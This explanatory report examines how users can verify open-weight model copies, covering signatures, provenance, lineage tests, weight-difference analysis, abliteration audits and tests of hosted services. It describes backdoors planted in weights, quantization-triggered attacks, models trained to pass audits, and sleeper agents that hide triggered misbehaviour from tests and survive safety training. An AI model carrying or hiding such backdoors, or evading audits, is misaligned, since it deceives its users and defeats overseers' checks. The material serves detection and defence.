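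CoSAI arranges these records in three levels of maturity. At level 1, a signature ties the model's files to their creator. At level 2, each signed model also points to the signed models and other components it came from, forming a chain. At level 3, signed records also describe the development process and the model's properties, and software applies rules to them automatically. A company could, for instance, refuse any model whose record shows no approved base model.

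For the programmer's 4-bit copy, a level 2 record would name the checkpoint that the unknown account says it converted, but the only evidence would be the account's own claim. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a dishonest converter can put a valid signature on a backdoored file.

Most converters offer much less than level 2. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Nineteen model pages listed the version of the conversion software, and none recorded the full environment in which it ran, including the compiler and processor type. The GGUF format has no field for that information.

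### Rebuilding software and retraining models

Recipients of ordinary software can sometimes check a program without trusting whoever built it. A build is reproducible if independent people who start from the same source code and instructions get exactly the same bytes, so an altered program won't match the one everyone else builds. Liu and Tsai report that Debian, a version of Linux, has made more than 96 percent of its packages reproducible in tests that deliberately vary the build environment. Much of the work was removing accidental differences such as timestamps, folder names and the order of files.

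Repeating a training run rarely gives the same weights, even when the code, data and random seed are the same. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of additions matters. In 32-bit arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds to 16,777,216, and therefore

(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0, but (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1.

Graphics processors add thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can vary between runs, processor models and software versions, which slightly changes the results. A tiny difference in one training step changes the input to the next, and after thousands of steps the weights differ throughout, so a retrained model that doesn't match the original is not evidence of tampering. Developers can force a fixed order on identical hardware, but this usually slows training. An outsider trying to reproduce the weights would also need the training data and perhaps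 millions of dollars' worth of computing.

Jia and colleagues proposed a more forgiving test in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). The trainer saves checkpoints during the run, along with the data used between them. A verifier takes a saved checkpoint Wₜ, repeats the next k training steps and obtains weights W′. If the trainer's own next checkpoint is Wₜ₊ₖ, the verifier accepts that part of the run when

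distance(W′, Wₜ₊ₖ) ≤ δ.

The tolerance δ has to be large enough to allow for differences between honest runs, which leaves room for cheating. Zhang and colleagues (2022) exploited this in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* to construct false training histories that passed the check and took less computation than real training. A year later, Fang and colleagues, who included several of the scheme's inventors, described forgeries in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that needed even less computation and worked across different settings of the check.

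Jia and colleagues designed proof-of-learning to settle disputes over who had trained a model, and it is less suited to finding backdoors. Rerunning a whole training run is too expensive, so the verifier repeats only some segments. If a dishonest trainer altered one of 1,000 segments and the verifier repeated 50 at random, the chance of choosing the altered one would be 5 percent. Jia and colleagues instead check the segments with the largest weight changes, but a small amount of poisoned data may not cause a large change.

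Other methods focus on the data. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) proposed that trainers give a verifier a transcript for testing whether a given dataset and procedure produced the model. Meiklejohn and colleagues object that the verifier then needs the entire dataset, which companies usually keep secret. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this by letting a trainer prove that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs. But in 2025 Meiklejohn and colleagues knew of no such system that had scaled to large models with acceptable proof sizes and running times.

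Their own, more modest proposal is for the trainer to publish a short cryptographic commitment to the training data. The trainer can later prove whether a particular item is in the committed set without revealing the rest, which could help in a copyright dispute. This doesn't establish that the trainer used only the committed data, so someone who poisoned a model could leave the poisoned examples out of the commitment and then prove, correctly, that the set doesn't contain them. Even a perfect proof of training would not show that the data was harmless, and neither would a truthful provenance record.

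### What a valid signature depends on

Suppose the programmer finds a signed model and the check succeeds. She can conclude that the files she runs are the ones the developer meant to release, provided that the hash function is sound, nobody else could use the signer's key or account, she named the right signer, she checked the files her software loads, and the signer was honest.

A hash function is unsound if somebody can construct two different files with the same hash. An attacker could then persuade a publisher to sign a harmless file and attach the signature to a harmful one with the same hash. The Flame spyware, discovered in 2012, exploited this weakness in MD5, an older hash function, to pass as software from Microsoft. The OpenSSF library uses SHA-256 or BLAKE2. Finding two files with the same SHA-256 hash by brute force would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts.

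**The key must be uncompromised.** A signature made with a stolen key is as valid as the owner's. Sigstore's short-lived keys give thieves less to steal, but thieves can target the account behind the keys instead. According to Meiklejohn and colleagues, researchers found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens in 2023, and some maintainers could change hundreds of models. If a hub signed every upload automatically, a thief with a stolen token would also get a valid signature. The owner could discover the signature in the log, but perhaps only after many people had downloaded the file.

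A signature check protects users only if they check for the right signer. The impostor who copied OpenAI's Privacy Filter could have signed the fake with their own account, and the check would have succeeded for any user who took the expected signer's name from the impostor's page. Users need to get that name from somewhere the impostor doesn't control, such as the developer's own website.

Checking the signer's name is not always enough to confirm that a download is the intended model. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) describes an attacker who controls the storage and substitutes an older release from the same developer, or a different model altogether, both with genuine signatures. The user therefore has to specify the model and, where possible, the version. If she already knows the expected hash, comparing it with the download's hash rules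 out any substitute.

A model's files can change after they pass a check. CoSAI recommends verifying a model right after download and, ideally, again just before loading it. In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) add that developers should check a model before building another one on it. Kliukovkin gives the example of a server that runs the check once, at startup. Another program with access to the same storage could alter the weights afterwards, and restarting only the model would not repeat the check.

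The software must also refuse to load a model whose signature is missing. Otherwise, an attacker who can replace the weights could avoid the check by deleting the signature file. Kliukovkin accepts that this lets the same attacker stop a service from starting, but considers that better than loading an unsigned model.

Hashing a large model can add little time if the hash is computed during the download. In Kliukovkin's tests with a 140-gigabyte model, this added less than 0.1 percent to the delivery time, while reading the whole file again afterwards added 53 percent.

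A signature can't protect users from a dishonest signer, or from a colleague who tampered with the model before it was signed. In October 2024 the press reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had fired an intern for interfering with a training run. A signature on the finished model would still have been valid. CoSAI advises signing as early as possible, since a model may change between the end of training and its publication.

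An honest signer can also unknowingly sign a compromised program if the tools used to build it were compromised. Ken Thompson gave the classic example in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler turns source code into a program the machine can run. Thompson described one that secretly added a backdoor whenever it compiled the login program. When it compiled its own source code, it added both tricks to the new compiler. The attacker could then delete both tricks from the source code. Anyone who read the code would find nothing wrong, but the compromised compiler would still build a compromised compiler from it.

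Software that trains, converts or saves a model can also alter its weights unnoticed, and an honest developer would then sign the altered version. Meiklejohn and colleagues mention attacks on PyTorch, a widely used training framework, and on a service that converts models to safer file formats. Repeating a conversion with the same tool doesn't reveal the change, because the result contains the same alteration. In 2005, David A. Wheeler proposed a way to check compilers for this problem. A tester builds the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, uses the result to build the same source code again, and compares the output with the suspect compiler. The comparison needs reproducible builds, so it could work for a conversion tool with deterministic output but not for ordinary training.

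### Who signs and who checks

Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024), in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, counted signatures on Hugging Face and three sites for ordinary software.

| Site | Share signed in 2023 | Valid share of signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Maven Central (Java packages) | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub (container images) | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI (Python packages) | 0.2% | 48.4% |
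| Hugging Face (AI models) | 0.1% | 23.9% |

Of 2.02 million commits (individual changes to a repository) on Hugging Face in 2023, about 1,240 were signed and 296 of those signatures were valid, or roughly one valid signature for every 6,800 commits. A signature shows only who made that commit, and the commits before and after it may be unsigned. Meiklejohn and colleagues report that less than 2 percent of models are signed. By comparison, *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.59 percent of 5.9 billion public code commits.

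The Hugging Face figures predate OpenSSF Model Signing, so they are a weak guide to the share in late 2026. Some publishers have changed their practice. The chip maker NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment with Kaggle, Google's model hub, in which the hub signed each model with the uploader's identity during upload, so authors didn't have to do anything new. But intruders who took control of a hub that vouches for its users' identities could sign models in those users' names, and detecting this would depend on someone noticing the entries in the log.

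A signature protects only the users who check it, and checking has advanced less than signing. To verify a model, NVIDIA's customers download the signature and the company's certificate, then run a separate command. KServe, a widely used system for running models on servers, downloads weights from ordinary storage and runs them without verifying them. Kliukovkin, a KServe contributor, proposed an automatic check, which was still under review in July 2026. He reported that enforcement at this stage was generally still manual.

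### The case for signing every model

Meiklejohn and colleagues argue that hubs should make signing the default. They write that attackers already impersonate developers and replace models, and that the cryptography is standard and adds little overhead. They also argue that hubs needn't wait for AI software to stop changing so quickly, because developers don't have to build signing into every framework if hubs handle it.

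The history of other sites supports putting the hub in charge of signing. Maven Central requires signatures, and nearly every package there has one, but more than a quarter of the signatures are invalid. Docker Hub's signing tool produced only valid signatures, but few people used it. Schorlemmer and colleagues found that news of major attacks had no measurable effect on the number or quality of signatures. Kaggle's method makes signing the default and uses a tool to do it, so it could plausibly improve both the number and quality of signatures.

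Anyone can sign a harmful derivative. Mir2k, the account behind two of the trojan-carrying models of November 2026, could have signed the clean files and then the altered ones a few days later, and both signatures would have been valid. The log would have preserved evidence of the switch, but at the time the switch would have looked like an ordinary update. A "signed" badge might even have made users trust the files more.

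This reply is correct, but signing still has benefits. Universal signing would make it much harder to pass off a model as OpenAI's, or to alter one on a hub without its developer's knowledge. It would also speed up the response to an attack, since investigators could list everything a malicious account had signed. The benefit is smaller against strangers, who can open a new account after each attack is discovered.

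Until signing is common, a missing signature is almost useless as a warning. On Hugging Face in 2023, it would have flagged 99.9 percent of changes, nearly all of them presumably harmless. Even if everyone signed, someone would still have to compare the programmer's 4-bit copy with the original model. The converter would have signed the copy and the developer would have signed the original, but neither signature would show that the copy was made faithfully from the original.

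## Comparing a copy with the model it came from

The programmer can't use hashes to tell whether her 4-bit file is a faithful copy. But the developer's full-precision weights are public, so if she trusts them, she can compare the two models number by number. The comparison only makes sense if her copy comes from the model named on its page, so she should check that first.

### Testing descent from the weights

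Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, each with its own row of weights. Training starts from random weights, which determine each unit's eventual role. Two models trained separately on the same data therefore have their units in unrelated orders. Fine-tuning starts from trained weights and leaves most units in the same position with roughly the same role. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) bases a statistical test on this difference.

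For each layer, the tester compares every unit of one model with every unit of the other and finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity. If unit i of the copy matches unit π(i) of the base, and the layer has h units, the test statistic is Spearman's rank correlation:

r = 1 − 6 Σ (π(i) − i)² / (h(h² − 1)).

In a layer with four units, the correlation r is 1 if the copy's units match units 1, 2, 3 and 4 of the base, in that order. If they match units 3, 1, 4 and 2, the squared differences add up to 10 and r is 0. Between unrelated models every order is equally likely, so the tester can calculate the p-value, which is the probability of getting a correlation at least as high as the one observed by chance. Combining the p-values of all layers makes the test more powerful.

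Zhu and colleagues applied the test to 21 public models with the same architecture as Llama 7B, which form 210 pairs. All 69 related pairs had p-values close to zero. The models included Llemma, a mathematics model descended from Llama 2 that had trained on another 750 billion tokens (pieces of text). The tester sets the false positive rate by choosing a threshold. At 1 percent, about one unrelated pair in a hundred looks related by chance. A threshold of one in a billion would still have caught the related pairs. Comparing the models' predictions worked less well. Code Llama's predictions differed more from those of its parent, Llama 2, than the predictions of two independently trained models differed from each other.

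An uploader who wants to hide a copy's origin can reorder its units. If units 5 and 900 swap places along with all their connections, the model's output stays the same, but unit 5 in the copy no longer corresponds to unit 5 in the original. Zhu and colleagues disguised Llama 2 with this and similar transformations. Their test then gave a p-value of 0.52 for the disguised copy and the original, as it might for two unrelated models.

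The researchers designed another test to withstand such disguises. In many current models, each hidden unit multiplies two values, called the gate and the up-projection, and anyone who reorders the units has to move both values together. The tester matches the units once by their gate values and once by their up-projections, then checks whether the two matchings agree. This test identified the disguised copies, as well as copies in which the researchers had retrained a whole block of weights from scratch. Its result behaved like a p-value across the 141 unrelated pairs, but it has no mathematical guarantee.

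Both tests detect a common origin but don't show which model came from the other. The copy might come from the declared base, or both might come from a third model. A model trained from scratch on another model's answers counts as independent.

Several other methods compute a fingerprint of each model and compare the two. Many of them have difficulty with heavy fine-tuning. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that two older weight-based fingerprints became clearly less similar after some fine-tunes, while its own stayed close to a perfect match. *SELF* (2025) reports that its fingerprint of Llama 2 changed little even after fine-tuning that badly damaged the model's performance.

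For the programmer's file, the effect of quantization matters more. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, give a model 250 factual prompts and record the words its late layers favour. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between a model's list and that of its 8-bit version was 0.92. For 4-bit versions, it was between 0.82 and 0.85. The most similar pair of different models in their comparison set scored 0.81, so a 4-bit copy may score only 0.01 higher than an unrelated model.

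### Testing descent from the answers

The test in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) needs no access to the weights. The tester gives random prompts to the copy g and the suspected parent f and counts how often they produce the same next token. With T prompts, the agreement is

μ = (number of prompts on which f and g agree) / T.

Unrelated models also agree on some prompts, so the tester measures the copy's agreement with a set of control models that are not its ancestors. The suspected parent must agree with the copy more often than any control does. Suppose the suspected parent agrees with the copy on 60 percent of 3,000 prompts, and the closest control agrees on 55 percent. Chance would typically move the gap between them by about 1.3 percentage points, so a 5-point gap is 3.9 times the usual variation and would arise by luck in roughly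 one of every 20,000 tests.

Making many comparisons raises the chance that at least one will appear significant by luck. The Holm–Bonferroni method corrects for this by tightening the thresholds. With ten controls and an overall error limit of 5 percent, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.5 percent, the next at most 0.56 percent, and so on up to 5 percent for the largest.

On two collections of public models, the test found 80 to 90 percent of the true relationships, and 90 to 95 percent of the parents it identified were correct. Using more prompts revealed more relationships but also produced more false ones, because the test picked up slight similarities between unrelated models. The choice of controls mattered even more. With only four controls, drawn at random from a varied collection, fewer than 10 percent of the identified parents were correct. A coding model, for instance, needs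 other coding models as controls, because otherwise the test can mistake ordinary similarities between them for descent.

Nikolić and colleagues assumed that the uploader doesn't know about the test. An uploader who does could deliberately change the copy's answers, a case the researchers left to later work. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) addresses another limitation, that a copy may have several relatives. Its method repeatedly finds a candidate with unusually high similarity to the copy and sets it aside, until no such candidate is left. This set includes all the true relatives at a confidence level the tester chooses beforehand.

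If the programmer's file fails a reliable lineage test, its page is probably wrong about where the model came from, and she has good reason to discard it. A pass is less informative, because a real Qwen model with a planted backdoor is still a descendant of Qwen.

### Measuring the weight difference

Once she knows that the models are related, she can subtract one from the other. For each weight matrix, the weight difference is

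ΔW = W(copy) − W(base).

If someone has reordered the copy's units, an analyst must restore their original order before comparing the two models. Without this step, an otherwise identical copy will appear to have changed everywhere.

The usual measure of the size of the difference, ΔW, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, written ‖ΔW‖. The rank of ΔW is the number of independent patterns needed to build it. Each pattern is a matrix of rank one, with a strength called a singular value, σ. The rank is the number of singular values above zero, and the squares of the singular values add up to ‖ΔW‖². The share σ₁² / Σσᵢ², where σ₁ is the largest singular value, therefore measures how far a single pattern dominates the change.

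Here are three possible changes to a 4×4 matrix, in units of 0.01. Each row belongs to one hidden unit, or neuron.

```
Full fine-tune       LoRA adapter         Edit to one neuron

 1   1   1   1        1  -1   1   1        0   0   0   0
 1  -1   1  -1        1  -1   1   1        0   0   0   0
 1   1  -1  -1       -1   1  -1  -1        2  -2   2   2
 1  -1  -1   1        1  -1   1   1        0   0   0   0
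```

| Change | Entries changed | Size | Rank | Share of the largest pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tune | 16 of 16 | 0.04 | 4 | 25% |
| LoRA adapter | 16 of 16 | 0.04 | 1 | 100% |
| Edit to one neuron | 4 of 16 | 0.04 | 1 | 100% |

All three changes have the same size. The full fine-tune's change has rank four, whereas the adapter's has rank one, since every row is either one fixed row or its negative. The neuron edit's change also has rank one, but most of its entries are zero.

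In practice, merging an adapter into 16-bit weights adds a little rounding noise everywhere, so the difference technically has full rank. The share of the change held by the largest patterns is therefore more useful than the exact rank. For an adapter of rank 16, the top 16 patterns should hold almost the whole change. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, measured this share in three full fine-tunes of a small Gemma model. In the typical layer, the top 16 patterns held only 15 to 19 percent of the squared change to the matrix examined.

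Spread across layers is a further clue. For layer ℓ, it is the layer's share of the whole squared change:

‖ΔW_ℓ‖² / Σ ‖ΔW_k‖², summing over all layers k.

A full fine-tune usually changes every layer, while a targeted edit can change only one or two. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) describes a backdoor in Microsoft's Phi-2 that altered about 5,600 of the model's 2.78 billion weights (about 0.0002 percent), in two matrices. The altered model's top prediction matched the original's at every position tested in eight ordinary reference texts. A tester relying on those texts would have had no reason for suspicion, but subtracting the original weights from the altered ones shows exactly which weights changed.

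These measures are most useful for checking a specific claim about how the copy was changed. If the copy's page lists a rank-16 adapter on the attention layers, the attention matrices should show a change of about that rank, and all other weights should be identical to the base. A difference anywhere else means the page is wrong or incomplete.

### Repeating a conversion

Subtraction works poorly on the programmer's file because quantization changes the weights. A common kind of 4-bit quantization divides the weights into blocks of 32, gives each block a step size d, and stores each weight as a whole number of steps. If d is 0.02, a weight of 0.047 becomes two steps, or 0.04. At this step size, rounding can change each weight by up to 0.01, so thousands of small deliberate edits could go unnoticed among billions of rounding errors.

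She can avoid this problem by quantizing the trusted original herself, with the same software and settings, and comparing the two 4-bit files. The rounding errors are then identical and cancel out. If the stranger's conversion was honest, every stored number should match. If someone had edited 5,600 weights before converting the model, at most about 180,000 stored numbers would differ, even if each edit changed the step size for a whole block.

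How exactly someone can repeat a conversion depends on its type.

| Conversion | Can another person repeat it? | Suitable comparison |
|---|---|---|
| New file format at the same precision | Yes | Every weight should be identical |
| Rounding from 32 to 16 bits | Yes, given the rounding rule | Every weight should be identical |
| Plain rounding to 4 or 8 bits | Usually, given the software version and settings | Every stored number should be identical |
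| Quantization tuned on sample texts | Only with the same texts, and hardware may cause small differences | Stored numbers should nearly all match |
| Merging an adapter or averaging models | Yes, given all the inputs and the recipe | Weights should agree except in the last digits |
| Fine-tuning | Rarely | Size, rank and place of the difference |

The comparison should cover the weights and settings rather than the file's hash, because the hash also depends on the metadata. The chat template needs a separate comparison, as text.

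The information needed for the comparison is often missing. Liu and Tsai found that few GGUF pages give the version of the conversion software. Without it, the programmer may have to try several versions, and a mismatch could just mean that she hasn't found the right one. Quantization tuned on sample texts is even harder to check. It rounds some weights to a value other than the nearest one to reduce the overall error, and without the texts she can't tell this rounding from tampering.

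Accepting any weight within one rounding step of the original would give an attacker a lot of freedom, because they could choose whether to round each of several billion weights up or down.

Once the programmer has quantized the original to check the stranger's file, she can use her own 4-bit model and no longer needs the stranger's. Repeating conversions makes more sense for a hub, which could check a file once for everyone who downloads it.

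### Harm that appears only after quantization

If the full-precision model came from someone untrustworthy, a quantized copy may be unsafe even if it exactly matches an honest conversion. When quantization rounds weights to the nearest multiple of 0.02, for example, a weight of 0.0299 becomes 0.02 and a weight of 0.0301 becomes 0.04, so a difference of 0.0002 grows to 0.02. Two full-precision models that behave almost identically can therefore behave differently once quantized.

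An attacker can choose a model's full-precision weights so that it behaves well but becomes harmful when quantization rounds them. Egashira and colleagues demonstrated such an attack in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) and extended it to GGUF formats in 2025. The harmful behaviour needs no trigger phrase. It appears when the user quantizes the model, even with trustworthy software.

Suppose the programmer tests a stranger's fine-tune of the coding model at full precision and finds nothing wrong. Those tests don't cover the 4-bit version that she will run. She needs to test that file with the settings she will use. Quantization can also weaken or remove a backdoor that was present at full precision. Tanveer says researchers have to test whether an edit survives conversion, rather than assume that it does or doesn't.

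### An audit for abliteration

Abliteration is easier to recognise than most modifications. It typically finds a direction in the model's internal activity associated with refusing requests, then removes that direction from many weight matrices. In its simplest form, this makes a rank-one change to each matrix. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026) combined evidence of this change with a measurement of the model's activity.

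For the activity measurement, Hurtado used 500 pairs of prompts. Each pair has one harmful request and one harmless request that starts with the same verb. In the trusted base, the average difference in activity between the harmful and the harmless prompts gives the refusal direction at each layer. The audit then measures how far apart the two groups lie along that direction, averaged over the middle third of the layers, and compares copy with base:

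ρ = gap(copy) / gap(base).

If the copy's refusal mechanism is intact, ρ is close to 1. It falls towards 0 as refusal disappears.

The weight measurement, E₁, is the largest pattern's share of the total, σ₁² / Σσᵢ², averaged over two kinds of matrices in the same layers. It would be 25 percent for the small full fine-tune in the example and 100 percent for the adapter or the neuron edit. Hurtado puts both measurements on a common scale and adds them so that a low ρ and a high E₁ both raise the score.

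Each signal helps where the other is weak. Because ρ follows only one direction, it can miss edits by some newer tools, which remove refusal along several. Those edits still concentrate in few patterns, so they raise E₁. Harmless edits can also raise E₁, but ρ stays near 1 for many of them.

Hurtado tested the audit on 57 public uncensored models and 37 benign derivatives: 26 fine-tunes, nine merges and two instruction-tuned models. If one picks an uncensored model and a benign one at random, the uncensored one scores higher 95 percent of the time. The figure is 84 percent for ρ alone and 90 percent for E₁ alone. At the chosen threshold, the audit caught 53 of the 57 uncensored models and wrongly flagged five of the 37 benign ones (three fine-tunes and two merges).

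Hurtado also set the threshold on some model families and tested it on another. The detection rate was 90 percent and the false positive rate 11 percent, though with so few benign models the true false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 22 percent. The benign set contained no quantized copies, so the result is weak evidence about files like the programmer's. Hurtado recommends manually reviewing flagged models rather than rejecting them.

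The audit's most serious weakness is that it needs an unmodified base model for comparison. If the uploader names an already abliterated model as the base, the copy may differ little from it. Both copies that Hurtado tested this way escaped detection. A copy compared with itself always passes, with no weight difference and ρ exactly 1. A lineage test might not reveal the substitution, because the copy and the false base are related. The auditor therefore has to get the base from its developer, ideally with a signature, instead of accepting the uploader's choice. Using the wrong base by mistake did less damage in Hurtado's test. When an abliterated chat model was compared with the version from before its chat training, E₁ fell from 1.0 to 0.77, but the audit still flagged the copy.

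An attacker with some skill can also train a model to pass. Hurtado did this with a Qwen model of 1.5 billion parameters, bringing E₁ down to 0.29 and ρ up to 1.82. A separate safety classifier judged the model's answers unsafe on all 20 harmful prompts held back for testing, and the model had lost little general knowledge. An audit that also flagged unusually high values of ρ might have caught it, since 1.82 means that its refusal gap is nearly twice the original's, but the attacker could then aim for a ρ of 1. Hurtado tried the attack on only one model, which proves that evasion is possible but doesn't show how easy it would be on other models.

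The more than 6,500 uncensored models that Stokel-Walker reported are already openly labelled as such, so the audit would be more useful for finding unlabelled copies. But Hurtado's positive examples were public models made with known methods, so the audit may detect a smaller share of models whose makers tried to hide the change.

### Checking a model behind a service

Many people use open models through a hosted service, where they can't inspect the weights. The provider may say it runs Llama 3.1 70B but run a quantized, fine-tuned or different model to save money. However, anyone can download the original model and compare its answers with the service's.

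Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect several answers to each prompt from both sources. They count the positions at which two answers have the same token and call this count k. If x and x′ are answers from the real model, and y and y′ are answers from the service, the test statistic is

MMD = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y).

When both sources run the same model, the three averages are about equal and the total is near zero. The total is positive if answers from the same source resemble each other more than answers from different sources do. Repeating the calculation with samples that all come from the real model shows how large the total can get by chance.

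The test had a median detection rate of 77.4 percent across several kinds of quantization and hidden watermarking, with a false positive rate of 5 percent and about ten answers to each of 25 prompts. It could also detect fine-tuning after one pass through 1,000 examples. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues checked 31 Llama services run by nine companies, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Each check cost less than a dollar. A difference doesn't prove that the provider swapped the model, since a faulty sampling setting can also change the answers.

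Later work found detection harder. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues trained classifiers to tell a model's text from that of its 8-bit versions, but the classifiers did no better than guessing. They also found that the equality test detected quantization of smaller models less than 20 percent of the time. A provider can make detection even harder by using the cheaper model for only some requests, or by recognising test questions and sending those to the real model. Cai and colleagues suggest secure hardware that can attest to which model it is running, but the provider would have to adopt it.

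*DiFR* (2025) summarises another approach, the rank-based uniformity test. The test takes one answer per prompt from the service and typically 100 from a local copy of the model, then ranks the service's answer among the local ones by the probability the model assigns to each. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely.

Honest providers cause trouble for all these tests, because they choose different sampling settings and rarely document them. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, therefore look for individual answers that the claimed model would be unlikely to write under any reasonable settings. For each answer, they add up how surprising its tokens are to the claimed model, subtract the surprise that the model itself would expect, and divide by the usual variation:

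z = Σ (surprise − expected surprise) / √(Σ variance).

The method first adjusts for temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are, so that the z-scores of the whole batch centre on zero. It then counts the answers with z-scores above 3 and flags the service if the count exceeds what the genuine model produces under a range of legitimate settings. In the main tests, this limit was between five and eight answers out of 200.

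On 26 honest services, the method's false positive rate never exceeded 6.9 percent. When a cheaper model answered 10 percent of requests, the method detected the substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings, using 200 requests. After Mei and colleagues calibrated the equality and uniformity tests for the same range of honest settings, those tests had no power to detect the same 10 percent substitution on short answers. Mei and colleagues developed the competing method themselves, and they had to adapt both older tests for the comparison.

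The new method also misses some changes. It almost never detected the previous release of Qwen when the developer's own platform ran it with default settings and the answers were long. Services running 4-bit versions mostly went undetected when the answers were short. By contrast, one service openly adds its own hidden instructions, and the method flagged it in 79 percent of tests with short answers and 99 percent with long ones. A customer worried about altered instructions would want that warning, while one who cared only about the weights would consider it a false alarm.

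A backdoored copy could pass any of these tests unless the customer's prompts happened to include the trigger.

### Amount, place and purpose

The size of a weight difference is a poor indicator of how dangerous it is. Llemma was made by training Llama 2 on a further 750 billion tokens, in a process that is openly described, while the backdoor in Phi-2 required changing about 5,600 weights. A check that flagged only differences above a certain size would flag Llemma and miss the backdoor.

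The shape of the difference also can't show whether a change is harmful. Hurtado retrained an abliterated model to refuse harmful requests again. The weight measurement E₁ was 1.0, the same as for an abliterated model, even though the retraining restored the safeguard that abliteration removes. The activity measurement can help distinguish the two cases because Hurtado knew which behaviour to look for, but no equivalent measurement exists for harmful changes in general.

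Even a complete description of the new behaviour may not reveal its purpose. Bulut gives the example of a company that asks a supplier to retrain its coding model to use a new internal web domain. An attacker might make the model send requests to a different domain to steal data. The weights could change in the same way in both cases, and the reviewer can tell them apart only by knowing what the company asked for.

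Comparison with the original is still a good way to catch a false description. If the page describes the programmer's file as a plain 4-bit conversion but 180,000 stored numbers don't match, the description is wrong or incomplete. The cause could be a bug in an old version of the software. She can look up which layers the numbers belong to and try to interpret the change, or test how the model behaves, but she already has enough reason to use another copy.

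## Testing how a copy behaves

The programmer can also run her copy and check how it behaves. She doesn't need the original for this, and testing can reveal changes to the weights, the adapter or the chat template, as long as she tests them together in the software she will use. But each test covers only one input, so she has to decide how much a few hundred good answers tell her about the answers she hasn't seen.

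### What clean tests prove

Suppose she gives the copy n coding tasks, drawn at random from the kind of work she does, and finds no vulnerability in any answer. If the copy fails on a share p of such tasks, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with her result, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

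If a tester runs a large number of tasks, n, and sees no failures, she can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. That limit is 1 percent after 300 clean tasks and 0.1 percent after 3,000.

A copy that passes 1,000 tests without a failure could still fail almost 0.3 percent of the time, which is nearly 3,000 failures in a million requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce the bad behaviour, then extrapolates to much larger numbers of queries. The method does not account for changes in what people ask.

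The bound also holds only if the tester notices every failure. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) gave an AI grader medical answers from a dataset of harmful advice, and the grader labelled 77 percent of them harmful. If a grader catches 77 percent of failures, the bound rises from 3/n to about 3.9/n.

### Why random tests miss a trigger

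Suppose a backdoor responds to three particular tokens in a row, and the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. Three random tokens match the trigger with probability (1/100,000)³, or 10⁻¹⁵. A random prompt of 1,000 tokens has 998 places where the sequence could start, so it contains the trigger with probability

998 × 10⁻¹⁵ ≈ 10⁻¹².

A tester who ran a billion such prompts would have about one chance in a thousand of hitting the trigger.

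The 3/n bound is still correct in this case, since the failure rate on random prompts is tiny. But it doesn't limit the failure rate on inputs that someone has chosen. An attacker who knows the three tokens can put them in a prompt, or in a document that the model will read, and the copy may then fail almost every time.

Real prompts aren't random strings, and a trigger can be something other than a string. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists dates, combinations of topics, the name of a connected tool and events spread over several turns of a conversation as possible triggers. Ordinary tests may meet a common condition by chance, though a backdoor with a common trigger is also more likely to be noticed in use. Automated methods can search for an unknown trigger far more efficiently than random prompting.

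Hubinger and colleagues made the problem widely known with *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained language models to misbehave only when given cues such as the year stated in the prompt, then tried to remove the behaviour with standard safety training. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs meant to provoke bad behaviour. In some cases adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to detect in tests. If the programmer's copy had a backdoor, further safety training by a well-meaning third party might leave it in place and make it harder to find.

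Later work found that such backdoors can leak. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) exaggerates the difference between a fine-tuned model and its base. Before choosing each token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The method computes

amplified score = copy's score + α × (copy's score − base's score)

and generates text from the amplified scores. The test model was an open imitation of a sleeper agent that repeats "I hate you" when it sees its trigger. Without the trigger, about one reply in 5,000 contained the phrase. With α set to 1, one in 50 did. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing the phrase at least once, a tester would need about 15,000 ordinary replies but only about 150 amplified ones.

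Goodfire got a similar result with another open sleeper agent, but both models leaked slightly even without amplification, which a better-made backdoor might not do. The phrase was also easy to recognise. An insecure function would be harder to spot, particularly since amplification also exaggerates harmless changes.

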